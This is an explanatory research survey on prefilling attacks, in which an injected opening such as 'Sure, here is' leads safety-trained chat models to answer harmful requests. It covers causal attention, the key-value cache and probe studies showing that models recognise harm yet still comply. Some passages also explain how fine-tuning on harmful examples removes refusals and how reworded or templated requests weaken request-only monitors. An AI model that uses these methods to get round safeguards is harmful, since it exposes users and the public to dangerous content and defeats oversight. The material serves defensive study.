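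Two other experiments in the same paper also suggest that the first few tokens are important to refusal, and neither uses a prefill. In one, the researchers retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Six weight updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes in its probabilities were at the start of the reply. In the other, they repeated this kind of retraining with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, which was much stronger for the first five tokens. After full retraining, the model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without the penalty and 4.6% with it. The second experiment is better evidence than the divergence curve because it shows that protecting mainly the first few tokens preserves most of the model's refusals.

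### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to training data, in which almost no reply begins to help and then refuses. Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on how much a model learns from each token. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

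A base model might seldom begin its reply with "I cannot", so training on an example refusal strongly changes its predictions for the first tokens. Once those words are in place, the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal, so training changes the later predictions less. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. If the base model is almost certain of every token after some position, and the training steps are small enough, its predictions after that position stay close to what they were before training.

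The proof needs near-certainty, but Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of around 0.5, at which the push on a token is still half its maximum. They accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, so the theorem explains why training favours early tokens but doesn't show that it leaves later ones unaffected. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already given a similar explanation, attributing shallow alignment to a training signal that is concentrated at the start of a reply and decays along it.

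More recent measurements suggest that safety training can be shallow to different degrees. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO scored an average of 3.3 across three models, and a method that trains in stages scored 9.0. Standard DPO did suppress the later tokens, but only about a third as strongly. The divergence also doesn't have to be at the very start. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to write an assessment before it decides how to respond, the divergence was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

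### Where the picture of reply types breaks down

A language model computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and repeats this for each new token. It has no list of reply types to choose from, so the Bayes example is a simplification when it treats the model as first picking a kind of reply and then writing it out.

The arithmetic is still exact if the priors are calculated from the model's own probabilities. Every complete reply the model could write to a request is classed as refusing, complying or turning back, and the prior for each group is the total probability of the replies in it. If the software samples from the model's probabilities without altering them, Bayes' rule gives the right share of each group after any prefix, because it follows from the product rule. This is true whether the model always turns back or never does.

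Whether the example describes real models therefore depends on its numbers, above all on the assumption that turning back is rare compared with complying. Both are rare in a safety-trained model's own replies to harmful requests, so ordinary tests provide little evidence about which is rarer, and training that scores those replies seldom changes the balance between them. The model is then likely to follow patterns from its pretraining text, in which people who agree to something mostly go on to do it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also supports this reading, because a base model showed the same collapse after a prefill as its safety-trained counterpart.

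Another test puts the harmful text later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues started with a refusal, cut it off at a random point, added the opening of a harmful answer and let the model continue. If the model were weighing all the evidence about a fixed kind of reply, a long stretch of refusal should count heavily against compliance. They tried this on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had given further training on ordinary refusals:

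| Length of the harmful text | At the start of the reply | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The refusal placed before the harmful text gave no measurable protection. One reading is that the latest words carry the most weight, and the model continues whichever kind of reply they belong to. This is simpler than adding to the mixture a kind of reply that refuses and then complies. If we add a new kind for every surprising result, the mixture no longer predicts anything. The result also limits the shallow-alignment diagnosis, because 25 tokens of harmful text overrode a refusal that lasted for many tokens and so was not shallow in the ordinary sense.

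Something like a gradual weighing of evidence does seem to happen over an ordinary prefix. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that internal signs of refusal faded step by step as the injected text grew longer, while signs that the request was harmful weakened but remained detectable.

The other difficulty is that the attacker, not the model, writes an injected prefix. In the worked example, the opening is strong evidence of compliance because complying replies contain it far more often than refusing ones. An attacker inserts the same words whatever the model would have written, so a reader who knew about the injection would consider the opening equally likely in both cases. The ratio would be 1 instead of 30,000, and the chance of refusal would stay at 99%. By that standard, a model that complies has wrongly taken someone else's agreement as evidence of what its own reply was going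 to be.

A model could avoid the mistake if it knew who had written the opening, but the chat format does not record who wrote it, and the models that Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested recognised inserted words only some of the time. A model could also refuse without knowing who wrote "Sure", because the harmful request is still in the text and is a reason to stop.

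## What causal attention fixes and what it leaves open

Whether a harmful request can still affect the reply after an injected agreement depends on attention, the operation that carries information from one position in a text to another. In causal attention, earlier words affect how the model processes later ones, but never the reverse. This fixes only the numbers that the model computes for earlier positions. It does not determine what the model writes next, or whether software can delete those earlier words.

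### The formula and its mask

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each hidden state. It combines the query at position i with the key at position j to get a score, which sets how much the value at j contributes to the result at i.

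Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, write the whole operation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. QKᵀ is then a table of scores for every pair of positions. The number d is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

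weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, u))

Here s(i, j) is the score after scaling and masking, and the sum runs over all positions u. The result at position i is the average of the values, weighted this way. A real layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

M is the mask. It has a 0 wherever position i may draw on position j and minus infinity wherever it may not. For causal attention:

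M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

Since exp(−∞) is 0, a later position gets a weight of exactly zero. For bidirectional attention, M is 0 everywhere.

The mask is separate from a model's learned weights. Dong and colleagues trained one set of weights under several masks, including causal and bidirectional ones. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with both kinds of attention usually did over one percentage point better when they could process the given part of a text bidirectionally, although their training had never combined the two kinds in this way.

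### A worked example

Suppose one attention head processes three tokens whose values are the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and all the attention scores are equal. Each position then takes a plain average of the values it can use. Under a causal mask, position 1 can use only its own value and gets 2, position 2 averages 2 and 4 and gets 3, and position 3 averages all three and gets 4. Under a bidirectional mask, every position averages all three and gets 4.

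Now add a fourth token with a value of 12:

| Position | Value | Causal, before | Causal, after | Bidirectional, before | Bidirectional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | – | 6 | – | 6 |

With the causal mask, the new token gets its own result and the three earlier results stay the same, whereas with the bidirectional mask those three change from 4 to 6.

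Position 4 gets 6 under either mask because nothing comes after it. A chat model always predicts its next token from the last position in the text, where the causal mask hides nothing.

The mask is applied before the softmax, and this order matters. If the software computed weights over all the tokens and only then set the later tokens' weights to zero, position 1's weight on itself would be 1/3 with three tokens and 1/4 with four, so its result would fall from about 0.67 to 0.5. The fourth token would have changed an earlier result by taking a share of the total. Setting the later tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax prevents this by removing them from that total as well.

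### Why stacking layers does not break the rule

The example has only one layer, while large models have dozens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) states that in a single layer of causal attention, the outputs at positions 1 to t depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to t. Information cannot reach earlier positions through several layers either, and *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof by induction.

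Let h(i, l) be the hidden state at position i after layer l. The claim is that, at every layer, h(i, l) depends only on tokens 1 to i.

1. Before the first layer, h(i, 0) encodes token i and its position number. It depends on no other token, so the claim holds for l = 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds after layer l − 1. In layer l, position i uses its own query and the keys and values at positions j ≤ i, because the mask gives all later positions zero weight. Each of these comes from a hidden state h(j, l − 1), which by assumption depends only on tokens 1 to j. Since j is at most i, the attention result at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i.
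3. The other steps in the layer work on each position separately, so they bring in no further tokens. The claim therefore holds after layer l, and by repetition after every layer.

The example extends to a second layer, again with equal scores. Under causal masks, the second layer turns the first layer's results of 2, 3 and 4 into 2, 2.5 and 3. Adding the fourth token produces a new result of 3.75 and leaves those three unchanged. But if the first layer were bidirectional, its first three results would each change from 4 to 6 when the fourth token arrived, and a causal second layer would pass the change on, so a single unmasked layer breaks the guarantee for all the layers above it.

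The proof also relies on the network's other steps processing each position separately. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) lists the usual ones: residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), normalisation and the feedforward network. Any other step that mixes positions would need its own argument. *Knowledge Packs* adds that the position code must depend only on the position's number. A code that counted backwards from the end of the text would change at every position whenever a token was added.

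### The key-value cache

To process a new token, a model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The proof shows that recomputing these would give the same result, so the software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. At each step, the model computes a query, key and value for the new token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every stored key.

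*Beyond Speedup* (2026) states that the cache reduces the work per step from the order of T² to the order of T for a text of T tokens. With 1,000 tokens, each causal head computes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 scores without the cache and 1,000 with it.

The cache speeds up the model without restricting it beyond what causal attention already does. If the software deleted the cache and recomputed everything, it would get the same states, apart from small rounding differences. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) builds on this by proposing that publishers compute the cache for a document once and supply it to others. The scheme works only if both sides use the same model and number format, and exactly identical states also require software that gives the same results on every run.

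*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache contains everything needed to continue a text. The next state of the cache depends only on its current state and the incoming token. The cache, like the chat format, therefore contains no separate record of who chose the tokens. If an attacker inserts "Sure, here is", the model has the same keys and values as if it had sampled those words itself.

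Engineers also use "prefill", as *DropKV* (2026) does, for the stage in which a model processes its prompt and fills the cache. Every reply involves this stage, whether or not there is an attack. If there is an injected prefix, the model processes it in this stage along with the request.

### What earlier positions miss

Causal attention measurably lowers accuracy when useful information arrives late. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about short passages. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which was close to their score with no passage.

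When the passage comes last, a model computes its hidden states for the options before it processes the passage, and it cannot update them afterward. The final position can attend to both the options and the passage, but it has to match them in a single step. The models could still repeat the options word for word about 95% of the time, so forgetting does not explain the drop.

Ok and Lee then changed the flow of information directly. When the passage came first, blocking the options from attending to it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, replacing the options' hidden states with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%. Repeating the options after the passage instead raised it to 62.8%. The original options' states didn't change, but the repeated options received new states that could draw on the passage.

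Writing out reasoning before answering also adds new positions that can attend to all the earlier text. On a Gemini 3 Flash model, this reduced the gap between the two orders from 11.8 percentage points to 2.0. The gap also fell for the 21 smaller models, from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but that result is harder to interpret because the scoring method changed between the two conditions and accuracy with reasoning was lower for both orders.

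The effect does not depend on attention specifically. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points, while Dream, a diffusion model with bidirectional attention, had almost no gap.

In a prefilling attack, the order of the text is more favourable than in the harder version of this quiz, because the request comes before the injected prefix and the model can use it when computing the prefix's states. The model cannot update those states afterwards. If it then writes "However, I shouldn't", the states for "Sure" remain the same, but the state for "However" can draw on both the request and the agreement, and every later token can attend to it. Ok and Lee describe the causal mask as a constraint on the representation rather than on the final prediction, which is also true here.

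### Fixed states and fixed tokens

The proof is about hidden states, whereas the tokens in an ordinary chat reply stay in place because the software only adds to the end. The attention formula doesn't require this rule, which is called append-only decoding.

Descriptions of language models often run the two together. Tarım and Onan, for example, mention in successive sentences that autoregressive models write under a causal mask and that they cannot undo a token. Both statements are true of ordinary chat models, but a model can have either property without the other:

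| | Append-only procedure | Procedure that can rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | Ordinary chat model | Causal model with a delete action |
| Bidirectional attention | Prefix language model, which is bidirectional over its input only | Diffusion model with remasking |

The clearest evidence that the causal mask does not prevent rewriting is a causal model with a delete action. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to use a backspace, which the model chooses as it does any other token. When it does, the software removes the last token and its entry in the key-value cache. Because attention is causal, the earlier entries never depended on the deleted token, so they need no correction and the deletion takes little compute.

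Cundy and Ermon tested the model on arithmetic after planting wrong digits in its answer, which act as a harmless injected prefix. In all four examples they show, the model deleted the planted digits. In one, the problem was 4354 + 33 in base 8, and the answer already began with a 5. The model deleted the 5 and wrote 4417, which differs in one digit from the correct answer, 4407.

Deleting or changing a token in the middle takes more work, because the model has to recompute the states from that position onwards. Cundy and Ermon show that the only edits that avoid this are adding a token to the end and removing tokens from the end. A transformer can process many positions in parallel, so the extra delay may be small. But recomputing the states would not undo an injected prefix's influence on the words that follow it, because the model chose those words with the prefix in place.

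*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) presents a small causal transformer that writes by issuing actions: insert a token, move the cursor, delete a token or stop. A separate program carries out these actions on the text. The model's only input is the history of its actions, which can be added to but not changed. After Reviser deletes a word from the text, the model therefore still has a record of typing and deleting it, whereas a backspace in SequenceMatch leaves no such record.

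A model that can delete text won't necessarily do so. Diab planted a single mistake as though the model had just typed it and measured the probability that the next action was to delete it. In versions of Reviser trained to correct themselves, the probability was 0.85 to 0.87 if the mistake repeated the previous token, 0.14 to 0.19 if it was a random token, and only 0.05 if it was a plausible but wrong token, about the same as for a correct one. An injected agreement is also plausible text, but Reviser has no safety training and at most 300 million parameters, so it is a poor guide to what a large chat model would do.

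The software can also prevent deletion. Reviser's program locks the prompt by giving a score of minus infinity to any action that would change it, which is also how causal attention blocks later positions. If a developer also locked an injected prefix, the model could not delete it, however it was trained.

A prefix language model has the opposite combination. It attends to its input in both directions, but this gives it no way to change the input's words or its own. Each input token can attend to every other input token, while each output token can attend to the whole input and the output so far. Dong and colleagues get this pattern from the same formula by changing which entries of M are minus infinity. The model still writes one token at a time and never goes back.

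A diffusion model with remasking has neither restriction. It fills in blank positions over several passes, attends in both directions, and can turn a filled position back into a blank. According to Tarım and Onan, the diffusion model LLaDA has no causal mask, so it reprocesses the whole text at each pass and cannot use an ordinary key-value cache.

Some diffusion models, however, cannot rewrite their tokens. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fills blanks in any order but cannot change a token once it has filled the position. The hidden state at that position can still change on the next pass, as the model fills in the words around it. In SequenceMatch, by contrast, the model can delete tokens, but the states of the remaining tokens never change.

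### What this means for an injected prefix

Suppose a request has n tokens, including the chat markers, and an injected prefix adds k more. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at position n + k. The causal mask blocks only later positions, so position n + k can attend to the whole request and the whole prefix. Softmax gives each of these positions a weight above zero, at least before rounding.

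Being able to attend to the request does not guarantee that the request will influence the output. Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the prefix leaves less for the request. If all the scores were equal, a 20-token request followed by a 5-token prefix would get 80% of the weight. In a real model the scores come from training and can be much higher for the prefix, as Wang, Chen and colleagues' attention measurements suggest.

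The mask therefore doesn't determine how likely a model is to refuse. After "Sure,", one causal model might give "however" a probability of 0.001 and another might give it 0.9, depending on their training and the rest of the text. Adding Xue and colleagues' "however" examples made Vicuna-13B switch from agreeing to refusing far more often on one set of requests, even though its weights, causal mask and append-only procedure stayed the same. So none of these three makes compliance inevitable after an agreement.

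Causal attention also prevents the injected prefix from altering any hidden state the model computed for the request, because the prefix comes later. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out that the state at the last token of the prompt is bit-for-bit identical with and without the prefill. Any information about the request that the model had computed by that point therefore remains available to later positions.

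This protection depends on the order of the text, and other attacks can get around it. Text before the request can change all of the request's states. An optimised suffix sits between the request and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it can change the state at the marker but not the request's states. An injected prefix comes after the marker and can change none of these states. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware could also overwrite the stored states, which the proof does not cover.

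With bidirectional attention, an injected agreement could change how a model processes the request, just as the fourth token changed all three earlier results in the numerical example. In a prefix language model, this depends on whether the software treats the injected text as input or output. The request's states stay the same if the text is treated as output, but if it is treated as input, the request's tokens can attend to it, and the model might process the request differently from the start.

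PreDiff-LM avoids this with a mixed attention mask. Reply tokens attend to the prompt and, in both directions, to one another, but prompt tokens attend only to earlier prompt tokens. Yao and colleagues chose this design to preserve what a causal model had already learned. In a controlled comparison, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 34.1 with fully bidirectional attention to 28.7. Although they did not intend the mask as a defence, it would also stop a prefix injected into the reply from changing the prompt's hidden states.

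In a fully bidirectional model, each position can attend to text both before and after it. If the model wrote a rejection later in the reply, that rejection could change how it processed both the request and the injected agreement on the next pass. The agreement could also change how the model processed the request, starting with the first pass, before the model had written anything.

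## Inside the model: harm recognised but not refused

An injected prefix cannot change the hidden states that a model computed for the request, but this matters only if those states encode that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, tested whether they do. The states indicated very clearly which requests were harmful, yet the models usually complied once their replies opened with "Sure, here is", and most of the study tries to explain why.

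### Measuring recognition with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as its input. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights and b the constant. If h is (3, 1), w is (1, −2) and b is 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. Because a probe can do so little, high accuracy means the information is present in a simple form, but it does not show that the model uses it.

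Kwon trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish harmful requests (from AdvBench) from ordinary instructions (from Alpaca). The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.990 on all four of the main models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Refusal, direct request | Refusal after the prefix | Mean harm score where the model complied | Mean harm score, harmless requests |
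|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.12 |

Kwon detected refusals by searching replies for stock refusal phrases, and checked the results by looking at 50 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies under attack. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 contained harmful content. For the other three models, an automatic rule classified 69% to 95% of the replies without a refusal phrase as substantively harmful. The attack therefore sharply reduces refusals, although the exact rates are less certain.

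Two larger models gave similar but weaker results. The prefix lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters. The requests that Phi-3-medium complied with had an average harm score of 0.96.

### What the mask guarantees and what needed measuring

Kwon points out that the harm score could not have fallen under attack, because the probe's input comes before the prefix. The measurement does show that the score was high to begin with.

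Kwon also reports that on Qwen2.5-1.5B, requests the model complied with scored as high as those it refused (0.975 and 0.966, respectively). This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two averages could hardly have differed much. The "refused" requests are those the model refused without a prefix, and it complied with nearly all of them once the prefix was added.

With a milder opening that only acknowledged the question, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, which allowed a better comparison. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best one. Request length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal. So recognising harm seems to make refusal more likely when the prefix still allows it, and a strong prefix seems to override that influence. With only 70 requests, this is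 moderate evidence.

A probe might also be detecting violent vocabulary instead of harm. Kwon compared AdvBench requests with and without such words and found almost identical average scores (0.983 and 0.982). Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), averaged about 0.2.

The probe may instead detect an upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat markers, cluster by whether the model will refuse. The researchers separated the two by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the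 answer at "No", though it could make the model refuse the request itself.

Kwon's probe uses the end of the prompt, where refusal should be easier to detect than harm. But Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the probe still gave those questions an average harm score of only 0.23. A probe that mainly detected upcoming refusals should have scored them much higher.

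### Putting the signal back

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state in that direction raises its harm score. Kwon added this direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's states during an attack, to see whether the model would refuse again. The test covered the four tokens of the prefix and the next 18 tokens of the reply.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal |
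|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| All 22 positions | 41% |

The first half was as effective as the whole, which gives the study its title, but that half includes the prefix. When Kwon changed only the states of tokens the model had written, and not those of the prefix, refusal was at most 3%. The change has to reach the attacker's words and then continue for several tokens. The change was also much less effective against a longer opening that promised detailed help, where refusal reached only 6% to 12%.

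Adding anything to a hidden state can disrupt a reply, so Kwon repeated the test with random directions of the same size. At the same layer, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases and the random directions in 14% on average. On requests not used to find the harm direction, the rates were 42% and 13%. About a third of the effect therefore does not depend on the direction being related to harm.

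Replacing the state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful requests brought refusal back to 100% at most layers. The control, which used the average state from harmless requests, did the same, so Kwon treats the result as an effect of disrupting the model, not of restoring information about harm.

Shifting the model towards its own refusing state restored refusal most strongly. Kwon recorded Qwen2.5-1.5B's average internal state early in its replies to 260 harmful requests, once without the prefix, when it refused, and once with it. Kwon then took the difference between the two averages, which represents the shift from complying to refusing, and added it during attacks using 100 other requests. Adding it over the first half of the reply raised refusal from almost zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size left refusal at 0%. On harmless requests with the same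 prefix, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini gave similar results, with 69% refusal against 2% for the random change.

This shows that the early states carry enough information to change whether the model refuses. It is weaker evidence of how the model decides to refuse, because the recorded states came from replies that were already refusals. Some of the difference may reflect what a model computes while writing an apology.

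### Cutting attention to the prefix

The prefix might directly influence only the first new token, with the rest of the reply following from there, or it might keep influencing later tokens directly. Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the model's new tokens to the prefix.

The method adds ln(1 − λ) to each prefix token's attention score before the softmax. When λ is 1, the added term is minus infinity, as in the causal mask, and the prefix gets no weight. When λ is 0.5, the term is about −0.69, which halves the prefix's weight before the softmax normalises the weights. As a control, Kwon blocked tokens elsewhere in the prompt that had received the same total attention as the prefix.

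| What Kwon blocked in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal | Replies with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 51% |
| Prefix, early in the reply | 24% | 18% |
| Prefix, later in the reply | 4% | 53% |
| Prefix, throughout the reply | 29% | 3% |
| Equal attention elsewhere, early | 1% | 50% |

Early attention to the prefix clearly matters, and the control rules out a general effect of removing attention. Halving the prefix's share of attention had no effect. Blocking attention to the prefix throughout almost eliminated harmful content, but the model refused less than a third of the time. The other replies mostly just dropped the harmful topic.

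The test probably understates the prefix's influence. The model predicts its first new token from the last position of the prefix, so blocking attention from new tokens cannot affect that prediction. Later tokens can then be influenced by the first one.

The prefix also had this effect while receiving only about 8% of the attention, averaged across layers and heads. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) offers a simplified proof that text at the start of a reply is more effective than text at the end of a prompt. The proof assumes that the last few tokens dominate attention, which the prefix did not need to do in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

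### The same effect without safety training

The blocking results have two possible interpretations. The prefix might actively suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model can no longer attend to the prefix. Or the model might just be continuing the text, as it would continue a recipe, and fail to stay on topic when it can no longer use the prefix.

Kwon tried to separate these explanations by testing base models, which have no trained refusal to suppress. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking early attention to the prefix reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the same intervention reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control.

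Blocking also removed similar shares of the harmful content, about 61% in the smaller base model and 65% in its safety-trained counterpart. If the prefix worked mainly by suppressing safety training, blocking should have had a much larger effect on the safety-trained model. The comparison is not exact, because the base model received plain text without a chat template, but it favours ordinary continuation as the explanation. Qi and colleagues similarly found that chat models predict much the same words as base models once they are a little way into a harmful answer.

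Safety training did have a small effect. In the safety-trained model, Kwon found that the blocking reduced the probability of the compliant continuation by 5.6 percentage points, and about 24% of that lost probability moved to words that begin a refusal. In the base model, the reduction was 17 points, and only 3% of it moved to those words. Kwon could not determine whether this reflects a suppressed mechanism recovering or a weaker tendency that appears when the main continuation fails.

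In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, blocking early attention to the prefix reduced harmful content to 0%, compared with 23% under the control. The refusal rate was 20%, slightly below the 24% without any blocking. Harmful content still depended on the prefix at this size, but blocking no longer restored refusal, which suggests that refusal is not a dependable fallback.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, give safety training a more active role. They studied a closely related attack on two 7-billion-parameter models, which moves text that invites continuation from inside the user's turn to just after it. They switched off individual attention heads, labelling them safety heads if the attack then succeeded more often and continuation heads if it succeeded less often. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered the attack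 success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

In another experiment, Kwon switched off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and the model still refused every request. The apparent conflict with Deng and colleagues' results may come from the test conditions. Kwon used direct requests, which the model refuses so reliably that losing one head may make no difference. Deng and colleagues tested heads during an attack, when refusal and compliance were more evenly balanced. Their results suggest that safety components can keep working during an attack but be outweighed by a stronger tendency to continue. That is compatible with Kwon's base-model result, but it makes "passive" a poor description of the whole process.

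### Evidence from other and larger models

Kwon's full set of causal tests covers only two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, mostly with 100 requests per condition. Other studies give evidence of the gap between recognising harm and refusing in more models, though few of them test prefilling directly.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models. Further training did not consistently improve this, but it did strengthen the step from recognition to refusal. In all 18 pairs, the chat model's feedforward networks pushed its predictions towards refusal words on harmful requests more strongly than the base model's did. The median share of this push from the last quarter of the layers was 23% in the base models and 64%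 in the chat models.

Weng and colleagues also found that, in six reasoning models, the push towards refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the answer. This may explain why prefilling is so effective. The model still does the computation that favours refusal at that position, but the software doesn't use the resulting prediction because the attacker has already supplied the next token. The researchers did not test this with injected prefixes.

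A reasoning model's tendency to refuse can also disappear at the end of its own reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in some poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal refusal signal was strong during reasoning but dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS can recognise harm and still be induced not to refuse. In these cases, a model could recognise harm and fail to refuse without anyone injecting an agreement.

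Recognition can survive much longer prefixes than Kwon's. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of replies and trained probes on the hidden states of those tokens. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on validation data across several model families, including GPT-OSS, and they still worked after harmful prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently less accurate. Information about harm remains available deep into a reply, but it may be hard to detect in the states the model uses to choose its next word. This fits the fading refusal signal that Yang and colleagues measured in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

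In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that rewrite the request. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, even when the rewritten request hid signs of harm at first, they reappeared while the model was writing a harmful reply. The researchers also measured how far the harm and refusal directions separate at each depth of the network, and the pattern in Llama-3.1-70B closely matched that in Llama-3.1-8B. This is evidence that larger models also represent harm and refusal separately, but it does not show that a prefix overrides refusal in the same way.

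*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also provides some evidence about recognition in the largest commercial models. It describes using probes on Google's Gemini models to detect harmful requests, particularly for cyberattacks. Kwon's explanation for why recognition doesn't lead to refusal has not been tested on models that large.

### Monitors that use only the request

A monitor that uses only the request's hidden states gives the same score with or without an injected prefix. A separate classifier that receives only the user's message has the same protection as a probe. Kwon notes that companies already screen requests this way, so the study's contribution is explaining why prefilling cannot affect such a screen.

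Kwon's probe caught all of the harmful requests in the attack test and flagged none of the harmless Alpaca instructions. The prefix could not affect this result, so it measures the probe's accuracy on direct requests. The probe was much less reliable on more difficult requests. Harmful requests from XSTest, which are worded differently, scored only 0.49 on average, just below the 0.5 threshold. Training on a second source of harmful requests raised that average to 0.89, but it also raised the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions that the probe flagged from 12% to 64%.

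An attacker can also change the request itself. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes on three models, using the last token of the prompt. The probes detected more than 99% of the direct requests in AdvBench, but missed a substantial fraction of requests from another dataset once the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak templates. Chua and colleagues found that two of the three attacks they studied, one that rewords a request and one that disguises it as code, reduced the harm signal before the model began to reply. Someone who combined such a change with an injected prefix could weaken both the monitor and the model's refusal.

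Other probes work better on some disguised requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes Latent Guard, which classifies requests by the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Another weakness is that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones in the Gemini study. Probes remain attractive because the model has already computed their input, so they need far less compute than a second language model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies a way to improve them by adding a classification instruction after the user's message in a temporary copy of the key-value cache. The software reads the resulting state, then discards the copy so that the instruction never becomes part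 of the conversation.

A monitor can instead wait until the model has started to reply. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a probe that averages the hidden states of the first few tokens the model writes after a prefix. This could catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. But these states come after the injected text and can draw on it, so the probe's input is no longer guaranteed to be independent of the prefix.

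## Whether a model can reconsider words it did not write

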